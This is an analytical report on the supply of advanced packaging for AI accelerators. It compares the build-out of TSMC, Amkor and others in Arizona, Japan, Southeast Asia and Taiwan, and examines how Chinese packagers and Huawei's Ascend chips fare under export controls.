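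Amkor's announcements give the Peoria plant's capacity as floor area, which can't be converted into wafers per month without knowing what equipment will be installed. The plant's contribution to AI chip supply also depends heavily on which packages it makes. TSMC and Amkor's October 2024 cooperation agreement named two TSMC processes that Peoria might offer, CoWoS and InFO. InFO is a thinner and simpler package that Apple uses for phone processors. Since Apple is the main customer, much of the first phase could go to phone chips and add nothing to the supply of accelerators.

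Amkor's Peoria plant will also need time to reach full output after it opens. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab needs one to two years to ramp up after it is built. Packaging lines may ramp faster than fabs, but Amkor will have to train a new workforce and qualify each customer's product. The plant therefore seems unlikely to package accelerators in large volumes before 2029.

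### Where dies from Phoenix go now

Until one of these plants opens, TSMC flies wafers for accelerators from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging.

Flying wafers from Arizona to be packaged elsewhere costs very little. A 300-millimetre silicon wafer weighs about 130 grams. If it weighs 1.3 kilograms with its protective carrier and air freight costs $10 a kilogram, shipping it costs $13. That is under a dollar per accelerator, because one wafer supplies enough working dies for at least 16 of them. The flight also adds only a few days to a production process that lasts months. TSMC therefore saves almost nothing on freight by packaging in Arizona, and the case for doing so depends on security, politics and what customers want.

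Packaging in Arizona would also require shipping HBM and substrates across the Pacific. SK hynix's plant in Indiana should shorten the route for some HBM after 2028, although the company will still fabricate the memory dies in South Korea. An accelerator packaged in Phoenix would be less exposed to a blockade of Taiwan but would still depend on Asia.

Many of the wafers made in Phoenix do not need CoWoS. Apple says the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar. If those chips average about 100 square millimetres, a wafer yields around 550 good ones, and Apple's order requires about 15,000 wafers a month. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the chips are smaller ones for watches. Apple still probably uses a large part of the fab's output, which is perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month.

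Accelerators need far more packaging per wafer. Under Epoch AI's yield assumptions, 10,000 wafers of reticle-sized dies would supply 160,000 to 270,000 two-die packages. TSMC would need 10,000 to 17,000 CoWoS wafers to package them with interposers of 3.5 reticles, or 18,000 to 30,000 with interposers of 5.5 reticles. Phoenix would therefore need at least as much packaging capacity as fabrication capacity, measured in wafers, to package its own accelerator dies. A small packaging plant would be useful as insurance, but TSMC would still have to fly most of the dies to Taiwan.

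Phoenix has one advanced packaging plant within a day's drive, Intel's in Rio Rancho, New Mexico. It opened in January 2024, less than three years after Intel announced it, and Intel uses it for EMIB and for Foveros, its method of stacking dies. The United States can already do CoWoS-class packaging, and a chip designer could in principle send TSMC dies from Phoenix to Rio Rancho. However, the designer would have to design its product for Intel's process from the start, because a package designed for CoWoS-L cannot simply move to a different plant when TSMC is full.

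### Japan

In March 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC was considering bringing CoWoS to Japan. The talks were at an early stage, and TSMC had not decided on a size or a date. Nothing public has come of them since. When Wei reviewed TSMC's overseas projects for investors in January 2026, he mentioned two chip fabs in Kumamoto but no packaging plant in Japan. In April he said the second fab would make 3-nanometre chips from 2028, and the plan was unchanged in October.

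The April decision may revive the idea. The first Kumamoto fab runs older processes for products such as image sensors, which don't need CoWoS. Wei listed AI chips among the uses of 3-nanometre capacity worldwide, along with smartphones, cars and the base dies of HBM stacks. If TSMC makes accelerator dies in Kumamoto in 2028, it will have to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, as it does with dies from Phoenix. But Kumamoto is about two hours from Taiwan by air, so TSMC has even less practical need for a packaging plant there than in Phoenix.

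TSMC has a packaging research centre in Tsukuba, near Tokyo. It opened a clean room there in June 2022, and the Japanese government paid about half of the ¥37 billion cost. The centre works with Japanese suppliers on materials and substrates for stacked and side-by-side dies. It makes no products for customers, so it does not add to TSMC's packaging capacity.

Rapidus, which the Japanese government helped set up in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, has more ambitious plans for packaging. It is building a pilot line in a Seiko Epson factory next to its own fab in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. In April 2024 the government approved up to ¥590 billion for Rapidus for the year, including ¥53.5 billion for packaging. Rapidus planned to begin work on the line in spring 2026. In December 2025 it exhibited an interposer made on a panel 600 millimetres square, four times the area of the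 first panels expected from TSMC.

Rapidus wants to make dies and package them at one site, which no company yet does outside Taiwan for leading accelerators. However, it is starting both steps at once and has never done either in volume. Its plan to start volume production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027 also leaves little time to develop a new kind of package.

### Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore

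Southeast Asia has packaged chips for decades. Intel opened its first plant in Penang, Malaysia, in 1972, and many other firms followed because wages were low and the government offered tax relief. Packaging was then the part of chipmaking that needed the most workers, and the region still does a large share of the world's ordinary assembly and testing.

Intel has gone furthest towards CoWoS-class packaging. In December 2021 it announced that it would invest about $7 billion in Malaysia over ten years, including in an advanced packaging plant in Penang due to start production in 2024. It later said the site would become its largest for stacked packages. The plant is well behind schedule. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in December 2025 that it was 99 percent complete, but a finished building still needs tools, trained staff and a qualified product. Intel made a heavy loss in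 2024 and cut its investment, so the delay may be due more to its finances than to any difficulty of building in Penang. Penang and Rio Rancho are the obvious places to package Google's accelerators in 2028 if the reported order goes ahead.

ASE has also expanded in Penang, where it started building two plants in November 2022 and opened the second in February 2025, as part of a $300 million programme. The programme is small for ASE, which plans to spend almost 40 times as much across the whole company in 2026 alone. When it announced the plants, ASE emphasised products such as power chips and image sensors. Its most demanding work remains in Taiwan, close to TSMC.

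Amkor opened a plant in Bac Ninh, in northern Vietnam, in October 2023, about 23 months after announcing it. The company took almost as long just to break ground in Peoria, Arizona. The two projects are not equally difficult, because Bac Ninh began with memory and with modules that combine several small chips for phones and other devices. Still, the comparison suggests that the delay in Arizona was not simply because Amkor is slow to build plants.

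Singapore supplies parts for accelerators, but plants elsewhere join them to the processor. Micron broke ground there in January 2025 on an HBM packaging plant, which is due to start operating in 2026 and contribute more to supply in 2027. UMC makes silicon interposers at its Singapore fab.

None of the owners has said that its Southeast Asian plants package leading AI accelerators in volume. The region has the workforce and buildings for a larger role, and Intel's Penang plant is the most likely to take it on. For now, a chip designer that wants an alternative to Taiwan cannot get one in Malaysia, Vietnam or Singapore by paying more.

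### Taiwan's packaging plants over the same years

While these projects were under way, TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity severalfold, almost entirely at plants in Taiwan. It started building a packaging plant in Zhunan, in the north-west of the island, in 2020 and opened it in June 2023. TSMC put the plant's planned capacity at more than a million wafers a year, or over 83,000 a month, across all its advanced packaging processes.

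In August 2024, TSMC bought a disused display factory in Tainan from the Taiwanese company Innolux for about $530 million. Refitting it was faster than building a new plant because a display factory already has a clean room, heavy-duty floors and large supplies of power and water. TSMC planned to start production there in late 2025. The factory was available because Taiwan's display industry had declined, and there is no similar opportunity in Arizona.

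The plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, are the best comparison with Arizona because TSMC built them from the ground up. Taiwan's government announced the first two in March 2024, and construction began that May. Workers soon uncovered archaeological remains, which halted work on one of the buildings for a time. The government had expected mass production in 2028. Both plants had reached it by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. That was about two years early, while Amkor fell more than a year behind schedule in Peoria.

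That July, TSMC broke ground on the second phase of the Chiayi site, where it will build three more packaging plants (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park*, 2026). *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the expansion is turning sugarcane fields in Taibao, a town of around 40,000 people, into one of the largest advanced packaging bases in the world. Not all of this capacity will be for accelerators, because Apple's newest phone processors also need advanced packaging.

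TSMC has planned five packaging plants for a single town in Taiwan and confirmed two for the United States. Unless its plans change, the share of CoWoS done in Taiwan will fall only slightly when packaging begins in Phoenix. By contrast, the city government expects Phoenix to have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once TSMC completes the fabs it has announced (City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*). TSMC has not published such a target for packaging.

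### Whether packaging moves faster than fabrication

People often assume that packaging will spread abroad before fabrication because packaging plants are cheaper and simpler. As a rough test, the next table gives construction intervals in months, using planned dates for the two packaging plants in Arizona.

| Site | Announcement to construction | Construction to production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
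| TSMC Phoenix, first fab | 11 | 43 | 54 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| Amkor Peoria, packaging | 22 | 28 (planned) | 50 |
| TSMC Phoenix, packaging | 13 | up to 32 (planned) | up to 45 |
| TSMC Chiayi, packaging | 2 | up to 26 | up to 28 |

Packaging plants in Arizona appear to take about 11 to 15 months less to build than fabs. That advantage may shrink, because neither packaging plant is finished and the fab's construction time includes TSMC's delays. It is also small compared with the difference in starting dates. TSMC began building its first Phoenix fab in April 2021 and its first packaging plant there five years later. If both Arizona packagers keep to their schedules, the state will have had an advanced fab for more than three years before it can package an accelerator.

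Location seems to matter more than the type of plant. TSMC took 32 months to build a fab in Kumamoto, about as long as it expects to need for packaging in Phoenix. In October 2026, TSMC decided to add a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and scheduled production for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. That is faster than any packaging plant in the table, even though a leading fab is a much larger project. TSMC may have begun preparing the site before the announcement, so the Tainan figure probably understates the time needed. The short interval before construction in Chiayi is probably understated for the same reason. The time from construction to production is a fairer measure, and it is also shorter for TSMC in Taiwan than in Arizona.

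### Why packaging came later

When TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020, CoWoS was a specialised process with a few customers. Apple was to be the site's largest customer, and TSMC could package phone chips in Taiwan at little extra cost. The AI boom began in late 2022, after TSMC had designed and largely built the first fab. If TSMC had foreseen the demand for CoWoS in 2025, it might have planned Phoenix differently, but adding lines in Taiwan would still have increased output sooner.

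American subsidies also favoured fabrication. In 2024 the US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for three Arizona fabs and Amkor up to $407 million for its packaging plant in Peoria, about a sixteenth as much. Amkor's award was larger as a share of investment, at roughly 20 percent of its original $2 billion compared with 10 percent of TSMC's planned $65 billion, but Amkor's was the only sizeable packaging project in Arizona.

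Tax relief is now worth more than the grants. In 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for semiconductor plants, including packaging plants, from 25 to 35 percent of qualifying investment, for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. If Amkor's whole $7 billion qualified, the credit would be worth about $2.5 billion, six times its grant. The deadline could help explain why TSMC started early work on its packaging plant in 2026 and broke ground on the fifth fab 27 days before the year ended. TSMC attributes the expansion to demand from American customers, while the Commerce Department credits a trade agreement the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. These explanations are compatible, and Wei has said that TSMC builds abroad only where its customers want plants and the company receives "a necessary level of government support".

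High American wages are a bigger problem for packaging than for fabrication, because packaging needs more workers for the same investment. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs, a $65 billion investment, to create 6,000 direct jobs, or about 92 per billion dollars. Amkor expects up to 3,000 jobs from a $7 billion investment in packaging, or about 430 per billion. By this crude measure, packaging needs almost five times as many workers. High wages also explain why firms moved packaging to Asia long before they moved most fabrication there.

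Higher packaging costs would probably not deter buyers of accelerators. If packaging in Arizona cost 50 percent more than Bernstein's estimate for CoWoS, a Rubin-class accelerator would cost about $475 more, or one or two percent of its price. Higher costs matter more to TSMC, which decides where to invest. Its finance chief said in October that overseas fabs would reduce the company's gross margin by close to two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in later years, as more American fabs start up. Two points of margin on TSMC's expected 2026 revenue is about $3.5 billion. With customers waiting for every CoWoS wafer, TSMC had little commercial reason to build the same line where it would cost more and take longer.

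Wei said in April that TSMC gives priority to land in Taiwan for its newest chipmaking process because production and research have to work closely together. TSMC began 3-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2022 and will begin it in Phoenix almost five years later. The same reasoning should apply to packaging, because TSMC now introduces a new generation of CoWoS every year. A Phoenix plant that opened in 2028 with 2026 package sizes could make very good accelerators, but designers who wanted the largest packages would still have to get them from Taiwan.

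The new fabs in Phoenix are a reason to expect packaging to follow. Each one adds dies that TSMC must fly to Taiwan, and American customers and officials have asked for a complete supply chain. TSMC is already committed to the fabs, so packaging beside them would add relatively little to the total cost. The two companies have now started building, which removes the main cause of delay so far. They still have to install tools, train staff and raise yields, which is slower and less predictable than construction, and no one has yet done this for CoWoS outside Taiwan.

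## Chinese advanced packaging under export controls

American export controls keep Huawei and other Chinese chip designers from using TSMC's leading fabs and CoWoS lines for their accelerators, so these companies have to get dies, memory and packaging mostly from Chinese suppliers. China is therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a country can do without TSMC's packaging. The experiment is imperfect because the controls restrict lithography tools and HBM more tightly than most packaging equipment. If Chinese packagers have done better than Chinese fabs, looser controls may be part of the reason.

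### The packaging firms

China had a large chip packaging industry long before it had AI accelerators to package. Its three biggest OSATs, JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian, reported 2024 revenues of about 36 billion, 24 billion and 14 billion yuan ($5 billion, $3.3 billion and $2 billion). Most of that revenue comes from ordinary packages for phones, memory, cars and computers. Tongfu has the most experience with large processors, because it bought control of AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang in 2016 and still works for AMD. Since 2023, JCET has offered XDFOI, a process that joins several dies over fine redistribution wiring. Huatian mostly packages simpler chips. None of the three reports its accelerator revenue separately.

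JCET and Tongfu are also building lines to stack HBM from dies made by CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). The Korean and American memory makers stack their own HBM.

SJ Semiconductor, the Chinese firm closest to matching CoWoS, is much smaller. SMIC, China's leading foundry, and JCET founded it in 2014 in Jiangyin, near Shanghai, and it listed on Shanghai's STAR Market in April 2026. GMT8 Press cites a consultancy's ranking that put it first in mainland China in 2024 by revenue from 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) presents the listing as part of Beijing's turn towards advanced packaging. According to TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO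 Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026), the company set out to raise 4.8 billion yuan (about $700 million) and earmarked about 4 billion yuan of it for a 3D packaging project.

SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), its report for the first half of the year, gives the stage each of its processes has reached. The middle column below adds the nearest TSMC equivalent.

| SJ Semiconductor's process | Nearest TSMC process | Stage in mid-2026 |
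|---|---|---|
| silicon interposer | CoWoS-S | large-scale production |
| interposer of redistribution wiring | CoWoS-R | small trial runs |
| silicon bridges | CoWoS-L | whole process validated |
| die stacking with microbumps | a solder-bump version of SoIC | large-scale production |
| die stacking with hybrid bonding | SoIC | whole process validated |

The silicon interposers are up to about three reticles in size and carry more than ten dies. The company also says it can make microbumps in volume at a pitch of 20 micrometres, finer than the usual 30 to 60, but it does not report yields.

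SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-chip packaging was about $265 million in the first half of 2026, or 54 percent of its total revenue of 3.41 billion yuan. Annualized, that is 4 to 5 percent of TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging in 2025. The ratio is probably higher by volume, since SJ Semiconductor's prices are probably lower than TSMC's.

SJ Semiconductor's capacity is less certain. According to local government figures relayed by Kaiyuan Securities analysts in June 2025, the company should be able to process 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packages and 80,000 a month of bumping (forming the solder contacts on wafers) once two projects in Jiangyin reach full output. The 16,000 figure would roughly equal TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2023, but it is a target and may include packages for phones. At the $12,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a CoWoS-S wafer, revenue of $265 million in six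 months would correspond to only 3,700 wafers a month, or 7,400 at half that price. Either the projects are unfinished, some lines are idle, or SJ Semiconductor charges far less than TSMC.

In May and June 2026 the company started building two plants, one in Jiangyin and one in Shanghai for stacked dies. Together they will cost 19.8 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion), a quarter of what ASE plans to invest in 2026 alone.

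As far as anyone has established, Huawei packages few chips under its own name, but it designs the packages and, increasingly, the memory. Patel and colleagues say Huawei aims to control the whole chain, from logic dies to memory and packaging.

### How an Ascend is put together

The original 910 in Huawei's Ascend line of accelerators already had several dies in one package, including a compute die made by TSMC. Die photographs described by Tom's Hardware show one compute die, a separate input/output die, four HBM stacks and two blank dies that even out the surface. For the 910B, Huawei redesigned the compute die so that SMIC could make it. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025) describes the 910C as essentially two 910Bs in one package.

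The 910C was Huawei's main product in 2025. According to Epoch AI, each of its two compute dies measures about 665 square millimetres and the package has 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Assuming the same stack size and spacing as in the earlier Blackwell calculation, the dies and memory would fit on an interposer of about 2,500 square millimetres, or three reticles. That is the largest silicon interposer SJ Semiconductor offers. If each half of the 910C has its own interposer, as two joined 910Bs might, packaging would be easier, but the link between the halves would be slower.

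TechInsights completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025. In several samples it found dies from TSMC and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei had obtained the TSMC dies through an intermediary. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said these were the same dies TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and selling them. In these samples, China's best accelerator of 2025 thus used foreign dies and memory, and the packaging was probably the most Chinese part of it.

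Nobody has publicly shown which company packaged the chip. TSMC says it never meant the dies for Huawei, so it is very unlikely to have packaged them, and a Chinese firm almost certainly did. SJ Semiconductor is the leading candidate because it runs the right process in volume and depends heavily on one customer. That customer provided 74.4 percent of its revenue in one half-year before its listing, according to 中财网's *盛合晶微切入AI芯片封测核心链 2.5D产能放量在即* (2026). The obvious guess is that the customer is Huawei. Other Chinese accelerator designers, including Hygon and Moore Threads, bought shares when SJ Semiconductor listed, perhaps to secure future capacity.

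The Ascend 950, Huawei's main product of 2026, has smaller dies. Its two compute dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, and a published image appears to show input/output dies beside them. Huawei sells the chip with two kinds of memory. The 950PR, with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, is for reading a user's prompt, which takes much arithmetic but less bandwidth. The 950DT, with 4 terabytes per second, is for generating the answer. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR has no HBM, because the memory in the image sits too far from the compute dies, and suggests that it uses something like the low-power memory in phones. If so, half of Huawei's output this year avoids the hardest part of a CoWoS-class package, the dense links to HBM.

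Sources disagree about the 950DT's memory. Epoch AI assumes it uses conventional stacks from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, plus some smuggled ones. *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (中财网, 2026) reports a broker's view that the 950 series carries HBM of Huawei's own design, built from five layers of silicon joined as whole wafers by hybrid bonding. According to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), Huawei will describe such a memory at a San Francisco conference in February 2027, with 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4. The conference paper will be good evidence that the design works, but it won't establish that Huawei ships it in hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A teardown of a 950DT could settle that quickly.

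In September 2026, Huawei announced the Ascend 960 and a large system built from it. The system has near-packaged optics, which convert signals to light beside the accelerator's package. Huawei claims to be the first to use them in such a system (Li, 2026, *Huawei Connect 2026*). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei split the chip into two versions and moved the training version forward by three quarters, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand. 中财网 expects the 960 in the first quarter of 2027, with memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second.

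### Many older dies in place of a few new ones

SMIC's best process in volume production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the 3-nanometre process TSMC uses for Rubin. SMIC cannot close that gap soon without EUV lithography, so Huawei adds transistors to a chip by putting more silicon in the package.

Smaller dies make this cheaper than it sounds. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is

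Y = e^(−D × A)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI uses an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. This implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The next table applies the same defect rate to the compute dies of the 910C and the 950, with a standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer.

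| | 665 mm² die (910C) | 400 mm² die (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die packages per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Working silicon per wafer | 9,400 mm² | 20,200 mm² |

Moving to the smaller die gives Huawei more than twice as much working silicon from the same wafer. The true defect rate is unknown, but the smaller die yields more whatever the rate. This gain is possible only because the packager can test dies first and discard the bad ones. If a fab bonded two untested 400-square-millimetre dies face to face, the yield would fall back to 12 percent, since both would have to be good. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discusses the same combination of smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way for China to offset its weak manufacturing processes.

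Using more dies to make up for lower transistor density takes a lot of silicon. At SMIC's full density, the two compute dies of an Ascend 950 hold at most 90 billion transistors, while NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion. To match that count, Huawei would need about 3,000 square millimetres of N+3 silicon, or seven to eight such dies. Matching Rubin's performance would take even more, because NVIDIA's chips do more computation per transistor. NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip, does 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic as a 950. Every extra die also needs circuits at its edges to exchange data with neighbouring dies, and these take up silicon and power without doing any arithmetic.

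The second drawback is higher power use, since older transistors need more energy for each operation and signals travel further. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, did about 1.7 times the arithmetic of NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack but drew nearly four times the power, or 2.3 times as much per operation. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei's customers can tolerate this more easily than an American data centre could, though the resulting heat inside the package is harder to deal with.

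Packaging yield also limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of 910C packages work. Each package has ten attachments, so this implies that 97.8 percent of attachments succeed, compared with the 99.8 percent implied by TSMC's stated yield. At a 97.8 percent success rate, a package with four compute dies, two input/output dies and eight memory stacks would work only 73 percent of the time. If Chinese packagers could raise their yield from 80 to 98 percent, Huawei would get over 22 percent more accelerators from the same HBM.

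Huawei avoids some of the costs of advanced packaging by connecting chips across packages instead of inside them. Its next system links 8,192 accelerators, compared with 72 in an NVIDIA rack. But Epoch AI notes that chips at opposite ends of such a system have to share narrow and possibly congested connections, and that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well the system handles this traffic. Spreading a workload over many weak chips works only if the heaviest traffic stays between nearby chips.

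### What limits output in 2026

Estimates of Huawei's production differ by a factor of five, mostly because they use different inputs. In the autumn of 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. These figures are for planned output, and the sources can't be checked.

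Patel and colleagues instead added up physical stocks. Huawei had more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. China had 13 million foreign HBM stacks, most of them bought before the controls on HBM took effect. At eight stacks per package, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They put Huawei's output at 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of that year. They expected CXMT's output of about 2 million stacks to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They estimated that SMIC's dies would have been enough for over 5 million if HBM had been unlimited.

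Epoch AI's later estimate is 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which agrees with the number that Huawei itself expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI builds it up from the memory available for each product:

| Product | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
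| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two estimates are closer than they look because both allow for about a quarter of a million accelerators from Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes four larger stacks per chip, while Patel and colleagues assumed eight. The estimates otherwise differ because Epoch AI counts memory that Patel and colleagues left out or thought Huawei would have used up. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei shipped it in a chip designed around its lower speed. Epoch AI takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement on Chinese HBM is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI also calls its own smuggling figures highly speculative.

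JP Morgan analysts are more cautious about logic dies. They think both SMIC's capacity and HBM supply limit output, according to 3DTested, which reposts their figures. They expected Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to get 300,000 to 350,000 large dies from SMIC in 2026, which suggests that many customers compete for the same production lines.

A rough calculation for Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends compares all three inputs. It assumes the die yields in the earlier table and an 80 percent packaging yield. It also assumes that SMIC makes every die, including those for the 910C. About 21 interposers, each the size of three reticles, fit on a wafer. The figure for logic wafer supply comes from SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC's 7-nanometre and more advanced processes.

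| Input | Needed for 1.5 million Ascends | Estimated supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 11,000 wafers a month | 60,000 wafers a month, for all SMIC's customers |
| Packaging | at most 7,400 wafers a month | 16,000 wafers a month planned at SJ Semiconductor alone |
| HBM | enough for 750,000 chips | enough for 240,000 chips from Chinese makers |

HBM is the only one of the three that falls short, and by a wide margin. Huawei covers the gap with foreign stacks that it may not be able to replace. The logic estimate is the least certain. If SMIC's yields are half what the table assumes, or if it gives phone processors priority, logic could be nearly as scarce as JP Morgan thinks. The packaging estimate depends on a target that SJ Semiconductor may not have reached. If the company charged TSMC's prices, its revenue suggests that it processed only 3,700 wafers a month, just enough for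 the 750,000 Ascends with HBM and none for other customers.

SJ Semiconductor's sales suggest that packaging is not the scarcest step in China's AI chip production. The company's revenue grew by 38.6 percent in 2025, to 6.52 billion yuan, but then almost stopped growing, staying close to 1.7 billion yuan in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Its revenue from multi-chip packaging in the first half was only 2.6 percent higher than a year earlier, while Huawei's output was on course to nearly double. If packaging were the scarcest step, SJ Semiconductor, as the country's leading packager, should have been able to sell any capacity it could add. Asked in September why growth had slowed, its managers cited market conditions, the mix of customers and products, and the supply of core materials. An investor at the same briefing was worried about excess packaging capacity in China.

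"Core materials" might mean substrates or HBM, which packagers have to wait for. Other possible explanations for the slowdown are that the 950PR needs a cheaper package than the 910C and that Huawei has moved some work elsewhere. None of these explanations would make packaging the bottleneck.

China's negotiators seem to share this view of the shortage. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This request would be strange if dies or packaging were holding Huawei back, although governments don't always ask for what they need most.

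JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished dies, and that packaging and module assembly take two more. Tom's Hardware compares this eight-month total with about three months at TSMC for similar processes. The two months for packaging are close to the eight weeks that Epoch AI allows between packaging and shipment for American designs, so most of the delay arises in the fab.

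Making an HBM stack also requires advanced packaging, because the manufacturer must drill vias through thinned memory dies and join eight or more of them without spoiling any. CXMT had about 250,000 wafers a month of memory capacity in September 2025, but SemiAnalysis puts its wafers for HBM at only 5,000 a month at the end of that year. China had the memory wafers but lacked the lines to turn them into good stacks. Although joining finished parts does not limit Chinese output, HBM stacking partly does, and JCET and Tongfu are investing in it.

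China's HBM shortage should ease. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even then, Huawei would produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, with all its sources of memory, it produces less than 4 percent as much. By 2028, the weakness of each chip matters nearly as much as the supply of memory, and making the chips stronger requires better dies and bigger packages.

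### Filings, press reports and teardowns

The evidence on Chinese packaging comes from people with something to gain, so each kind needs to be weighed separately. SJ Semiconductor's half-year accounts are unaudited, but its directors are legally liable for them, and the reported growth of only 2.6 percent makes it unlikely that the company inflated its numbers. Its technical claims need more care. It says there is no generation gap between its silicon interposers and those of the world's leading firms. Taken literally, this is defensible, since TSMC's own silicon interposers stop at 3.3 reticles. But TSMC now makes its largest packages with silicon bridges, and SJ Semiconductor says its own silicon-bridge process was not yet in production. The stage the company reports for each process is more informative than how it describes the technology, because calling a process "validated" concedes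 that customers aren't buying it yet.

The information companies omit can matter as much as what they disclose. The STAR Market Daily reported in June that SJ Semiconductor's managers avoided a question about the capacity they were building with the listing proceeds. No Chinese packager has published a yield for accelerators comparable to TSMC's 98 percent.

Chinese state media report company finances more reliably than their reputation suggests. The Securities Times, which belongs to the People's Daily group, reported both an investor's question about overcapacity and a 16 percent fall in SJ Semiconductor's second-quarter profit. On technical breakthroughs, the Chinese press mostly repeats company announcements. For instance, the news that SJ Semiconductor had validated a six-reticle package with silicon bridges was a single sentence from the company (东方财富网's *盛合晶微：单颗封装尺寸达6倍光罩的2.5D硅桥技术完成阶段性验证*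 (2026)). Such reports are good evidence of what a firm wanted investors to believe at the time. Brokers' notes are weaker evidence still, since they usually rest on the same announcements and end by recommending the shares.

Teardowns are the hardest evidence to fake, because a die carries its maker's marks however the package is labeled. Without them, outsiders might have credited SMIC with the 910C. But a laboratory opens only a few chips, and they were made months earlier. If half of all 910Cs had contained SMIC dies, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that three chips picked at random all had TSMC dies. A teardown also can't reveal how many packages failed for each one that worked. It can show that China can make something, but volumes have to come from estimates like Epoch AI's.

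### The lag behind TSMC

The fairest way to measure China's lag is to find the year TSMC first made products in volume that are comparable to what Chinese firms ship now. In the table, Chinese dates up to 2026 come from the products and filings above, and later dates are estimates or plans. The transistor densities of TSMC's older processes are published estimates.

| Step | TSMC | China | Lag in years |
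|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer of about three reticles | 2021 | 2025–26 | 4–5 |
| Interposer of redistribution wiring | 2023 | trial runs in 2026 | at least 3–4 |
| Silicon bridges | 2024 | perhaps 2028 | about 4 |
| Hybrid-bonded processor | 2022 | 2026, in a phone chip | about 4 |
| First 7-nanometre logic | 2018 | 2023 | 5 |
| Logic at about 113 million transistors per mm² | 2019–20 | 2025–26 | 6 |
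| Logic at about 137 million transistors per mm² | 2020 | about 2028 | 8 |

Among the packaging entries, China's date for a three-reticle interposer is uncertain. The 910C shipped in volume in 2025 and would fit on one, but it may use two smaller interposers, in which case the date is that of SJ Semiconductor's 2026 filing. For silicon bridges, TSMC's date is that of NVIDIA's Blackwell, which TechInsights identified as the first commercial product with CoWoS-L, according to Semiconductor Digest. SJ Semiconductor said in October 2026 that its version was ready for customers to try, and reaching volume production two years later would be quick. The hybrid-bonded phone chip is Huawei's new Kirin, which splits some of its logic between two layers. Huawei calls the method LogicFolding and reports 54 percent more transistors per unit of area and 41 percent less power. TSMC's first hybrid-bonded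 products, for AMD, put memory on top of a processor, which is easier than splitting the logic. But a phone chip is small and runs cool, and Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend until 2030.

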